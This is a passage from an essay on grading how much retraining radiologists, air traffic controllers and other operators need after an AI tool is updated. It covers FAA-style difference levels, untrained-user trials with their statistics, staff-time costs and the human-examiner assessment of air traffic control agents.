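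Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the tool miss more patients. If it used to flag 92 of every 100 collapsed lungs and now flags 88, it misses 12 instead of 8, and nothing on the screen shows this. Radiologists need to know that a missing flag is less reassuring than it was, but they read the X-ray the same way as before, so Level B seems right. The quiz should ask what they would do with an unflagged X-ray from a patient with sudden chest pain, not whether they remember the number 70. This is the most doubtful of the four levels, because people can know that an AI has changed and still rely on it as they used to.

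The new type of error can arise when a supplier retrains a model on data from elsewhere. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect collapsed lungs at three American hospitals, then retrained each model on 5,000 X-rays from one of the others. They measured the chance that a model would score a patient with a collapsed lung higher than a patient without one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Retraining raised this chance by 0.075 on average at the new hospital, but lowered it from about 0.86 to 0.68 at the original hospital. These were the researchers' own models, and a manufacturer would probably keep the original hospital's X-rays in the training data, which should reduce the loss. Still, a supplier could honestly announce an improvement even though the tool had become worse for an existing customer.

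A bulletin could tell radiologists about the missed cases, but spotting them is a skill. They need to practice on X-rays where the tool has failed to flag a problem and find out straight away whether they caught it, so the training is Level C.

The reordered list needs Level D because it combines with the other changes. Suppose 40 X-rays are waiting, a radiologist reads ten an hour, and an X-ray of a collapsed lung arrives that the tool fails to flag. If the radiologist reads the X-rays in order of arrival, the patient waits four hours. If two flagged X-rays arrive each hour and go to the front, the radiologist reads only eight of the others, and the patient waits five hours. The higher threshold and the new type of error both put more patients in this position. Radiologists have to learn to look down the list for patients the tool has missed while the phone rings and new X-rays arrive, and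 they can't practise that on one X-ray at a time.

Under the FAA's method, the highest row sets the overall entry, so the update is D/D. But an aircraft's table is written for pilots, whereas a hospital's would need a column for each job. Emergency doctors who see the flags but never work through the list, for example, may need only Level B. New kinds of user need different training. Wu and colleagues describe a triage product whose permitted users widened from radiologists to medical professionals generally. The new users had no habits to unlearn, but differences training would have made little sense to them because they had no base version to compare the product with.

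Level E would suit a later version that reported some X-rays as normal without showing them to a radiologist. Radiologists would then supervise the system instead of reading every X-ray, which calls for a full course and probably a separate authorisation.

Ferrario and Hatherley include new thresholds, new screens and new training data among the changes that can matter when a high-risk system is assessed under EU law. A supplier that already sorts its changes for that assessment could add a column to its list for what users need to learn about each one.

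### Testing the levels on staff who know only the old version

These levels are guesses until somebody tests them. A good template is the FAA's T1 test, in which pilots who know only the old aircraft fly the new one without training.

The hospital recruits 40 radiologists who use the old version regularly and have never seen the new one. They read past X-rays whose diagnoses the hospital already knows, so no patient depends on the result. In the morning, all 40 work through a simulated list with the old version. In the afternoon, 20 of them switch to the new version for a second list, knowing that the tool has been updated but not how. The other 20 stay on the old version, which lets the hospital separate the effect of the update from that of tiredness. Half of each group gets the two lists in the opposite order, in case one is harder.

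The lists include a few X-rays on which the versions differ: one at 65% suspicion, one of a patient lying down, and one that the new version puts near the bottom. There should be only a few, or the radiologists will work out what the test is about. The hospital decides beforehand what counts as a failure, such as missing a collapsed lung or leaving it unread for too long. It judges the combined result of radiologist and tool, as Horvitz and colleagues recommend, not the tool's accuracy alone. It should also promise that the results won't harm anyone's career. Under a similar FAA rule, failing a check during one of the agency's evaluations doesn't count against the pilot's certificate.

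If everyone copes without training, Level A or B is probably enough. If several radiologists fail on the patients who were lying down, radiologists need to practice handling that difference, and the hospital should test the resulting course on people who were not in the first trial.

A clean result proves less than it seems to. If *n* people try the new version and none of them fails, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

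*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The limit is about 14% for 20 people and about 5% for 60. In a group of hospitals with 100 radiologists, 14 could be prone to a mistake that none of the 20 made. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 people.

Small trials are much better at showing that training is needed than at showing that it isn't. If 30% of radiologists would make a certain mistake, the chance that none of 20 would make it is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. The hospital should therefore take even a few extra failures seriously, but it should not drop a course for a dangerous change because 20 people managed without it.

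Giving each of 20 radiologists three difficult X-rays does not make up for having too few people, because someone who is misled by the first is likely to be misled by the others. Hospitals that use the same version could pool their staff instead, and the supplier is in a good position to organise this. Even in a larger trial, radiologists who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than they would be at three in the morning, and a one-day trial can't show how much less they will check after six months with the new version.

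### Frequent and unlisted changes

Some AI products change too fast for such a trial, but medical devices have changed more slowly. Wu and colleagues found in FDA records that 101 of 416 AI devices had been updated at least once by July 2023. The median gap was 17 months and the shortest 3.5, which is enough time to design a trial and train a department. Manufacturers had reported retraining only six devices on new data. These figures are old and cover only updates that went through a new submission. The FDA now authorises change control plans that let manufacturers retrain without one, so the pace has probably increased.

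When a hosted language model can change several times in two months, the best response is to update less often. An organisation can stay on a fixed version, switch twice a year, and train its staff on everything that has changed since their last course. It will get improvements and fixes later, and it can stay on a fixed version only while the supplier keeps that version running.

Another possibility is to train people once for a range of versions. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that one trained model does not describe the next, so the accuracy a provider declares under EU law should apply to its method of producing versions. A hospital could treat training the same way. If a change control plan lets the threshold range from 60% to 80%, radiologists could learn from the start to work at both ends of the range, and would need only a notice when the threshold moved. This would not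 have helped with the patients who were lying down, because a plan that limits the overall error rate does not show which patients the next version will miss.

Nobody can grade the difference between two versions of a model without knowing what changed. Wu and colleagues found 22 devices whose manufacturers reported a change to the model without specifying it, in phrases such as "additional algorithmic enhancements". Zietsman's rule would partly solve this. If an unexplained change suspended the operators' qualification, the hospital would have to run a trial or refuse the update, and the supplier would lose sales until it explained the change.

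That would not help with differences the supplier hasn't discovered, so someone has to keep checking for them after the release. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the hypothetical example of experienced air traffic controllers who continually test an AI system, collect the errors that colleagues in different sectors have noticed, and decide when controllers should use it. A senior radiologist could do the same and raise a difference from B to C if reports justified it. This would not protect the first patients affected, so tiered retraining needs to be combined with a staged release that keeps their number small.

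### Users without a fixed task

A pilot's check works because examiners know what a good landing looks like. But an office worker might use one chatbot to translate a letter, tidy a spreadsheet and prepare for a difficult meeting. A list of differences between versions couldn't cover all that work, and an examiner couldn't say what should count as a pass.

An employer can grade changes only in the few uses where a mistake matters. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers approve letters drafted by a language model. If a new version applies one of the policy's exclusions differently, the insurer can assign that difference a training level, have the handlers practise on old claims, and test them on new ones. But people who use a chatbot privately have no employer to choose the important tasks or check their work. The objection holds for them, and a clear notice of the change is about as much as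 a supplier can offer.

### Who decides that a change is minor?

Whoever pays for retraining has a reason to call a change minor. Boeing's promise to Southwest shows how strong that reason can be for a supplier, but the hospital has one too, because it pays for the staff time. Letting the customer decide whether a change is minor therefore wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests borrowing aviation's distinction between minor and major design changes, so that minor model updates get little or no oversight and major ones get a full re-evaluation. The proposal concerns product approval, but it would be tempting to tier retraining the same way. In aviation, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, balance, structural strength or reliability. Language models have no property like weight that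 engineers could measure to predict whether a change will surprise users.

Numerical triggers leave less room for dispute. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) includes some among its conditions for recertifying Air Sight, a machine-learning system for aircraft. Its developers must seek certification again if accuracy drops below a set level, the data or the model's architecture changes by more than 30%, the system gets a new mission, they revise its confidence thresholds, or they find new ways it fails. The last two conditions would have applied to changes to the hospital's X-ray tool. The 30% limit is less convincing as a trigger for retraining people, since a much smaller change in the data could produce an error that radiologists had never seen.

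It would be better to grade an update by its effect on operators and have someone outside both organisations approve the level. The untrained trial helps because a supplier that calls a change minor would have to explain why eight of 20 radiologists missed a collapsed lung. Someone independent still has to choose the X-rays, or the supplier could leave out the difficult ones.

### The cost in staff time

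If a hospital gives 500 staff four hours of training for each of six updates a year, the total is

500 × 4 × 6 = 12,000 hours.

That is three eight-hour days for each person, and in total the work of seven or eight full-time staff if each works about 1,600 hours a year. This covers only one tool, and a hospital with ten such tools could not spare the time for all of them.

Tiers are meant to avoid giving everyone the same course. Suppose four of the six updates need only a ten-minute notice, one needs a half-hour tutorial and quiz, and one needs the full four hours, but only for the 100 people who work through the list.

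| Updates | People | Time for each update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at Level A | 500 | 10 minutes | 333 hours |
| One at Level B | 500 | 30 minutes | 250 hours |
| One at Level D | 100 | 4 hours | 400 hours |
| All six | | | 983 hours |

This is about 8% of the original figure. The saving depends on the mix of updates, which is invented here, and on the levels being right.

Trials also take up the hospital's staff time. A trial in which 40 people spend six hours each takes 240 hours. That is worthwhile when it might show that a course taking all 500 staff a total of 2,000 hours is unnecessary, but not for an update that needs only a notice, since the notice itself takes only 83 hours of staff time in total. Trials therefore make sense only when there is real doubt about which level of retraining an update needs, and someone has to judge which updates those are.

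### Could the AI take the test instead?

An organisation could spend the money on examining the AI as if it were a trainee. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt at this with NATS, the main British air traffic control company. New controllers there take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in a simulator. The researchers rebuilt the exercises for software and kept the final assessments hidden, as they are from human trainees.

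Each AI agent controlled simulated traffic for three half-hour runs while an instructor watched and wrote a report. An assessor then rated the agent satisfactory or unsatisfactory in safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and the agent had to be satisfactory in all four to pass. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, which human trainees must also pass.

In January 2025, assessors rated an agent called Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, unsatisfactory in all four areas. They rated another agent, Falcon, which searches for efficient routes, satisfactory only in coordination, which means handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed. The developers revised Hawk using the assessors' comments, and in August it was satisfactory in every area except safety. The retest seems to have used the same three exercises, so part of the improvement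 may not carry over to other exercises.

The safety result is the best argument for using human examiners. The examiners noted that Hawk kept aircraft the required distance apart throughout, so a computer counting only violations would have given it full marks. But on six occasions it relied on things going to plan, whereas controllers must give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes. The examiners' judgements were also reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed about as well on the software's runs as on the trainees'.

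Ninety minutes is far too short to reveal rare errors, though. An agent that made a serious mistake once every ten hours on average would have an 86% chance of getting through without one. The same is true of a human trainee, but an AI's fault affects every copy. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that one thorough test can also cover every copy, while nobody has the time to test every human operator in depth. Lohn thought licensing AI as an operator was promising but not a near-term solution, and that software standards suited it better. Carvell and colleagues have since made licensing more practical, but an AI should have to pass many more hours of testing than a trainee does, and there are too few instructors to watch all of those hours.

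According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), an FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices suggests that modified devices could repeat benchmark tests. The discussion paper also raises the question of how to evaluate a machine that supervises another machine. If a hospital used such a pair, it would have to test both machines after an update to either, because the update could disrupt the supervision.

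Even if the AI passed its assessment, its supervisors might not be ready. The revised Hawk spots conflicts earlier and moves aircraft into position in advance. A controller who had learned to supervise the old Hawk might see the revised one turn an aircraft for no obvious reason, assume a fault and intervene, possibly making things worse. Carvell and colleagues' assessment could not have revealed this problem, because no controller was supervising. Testing the AI can replace retraining only where no human supervises it or takes over when it fails.

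### Where tiers fit best and worst

Tiered retraining suits a tool that has one job, numbered versions, cases with known right answers, and users whose employer can take them off duty for training. X-ray triage tools and software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts meet all these conditions. Europe already requires controllers to take an approved course when a safety assessment shows they need one, so adding a common scale of tiers would be a fairly small step. A fixed version of a language model that a company uses for one kind of letter nearly meets the conditions too.

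Even there, five levels may be too many to start with. Aviation experts disagree about where some of the boundaries lie, and a hospital has no board of specialists to settle them. Three levels would be easier to apply: a notice, a tutorial with a quiz, and practice with a test. The hospital could split the third later if it found that some changes needed a simulated shift and others needed only an hour of practice on old X-rays.

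Driver assistance is a harder case. The task is clear and the versions are numbered, but drivers have no employer to retrain them, and few will ever use a simulator. A compulsory quiz like XPeng's covers Level B at most. If a change would require drivers to practice, the carmaker should probably redesign the function to remove that need, or not release it to the public.

Tiered retraining works least well when a general assistant changes without notice and people use it for any task they like. The supplier might replace a version before anyone had assigned it a tier. Tiers would be even harder to apply to an assistant that adapts to each user, because every user would need a separate list of differences. In these cases, an employer would do better to spend its money on having people check important work, whichever version produced it.
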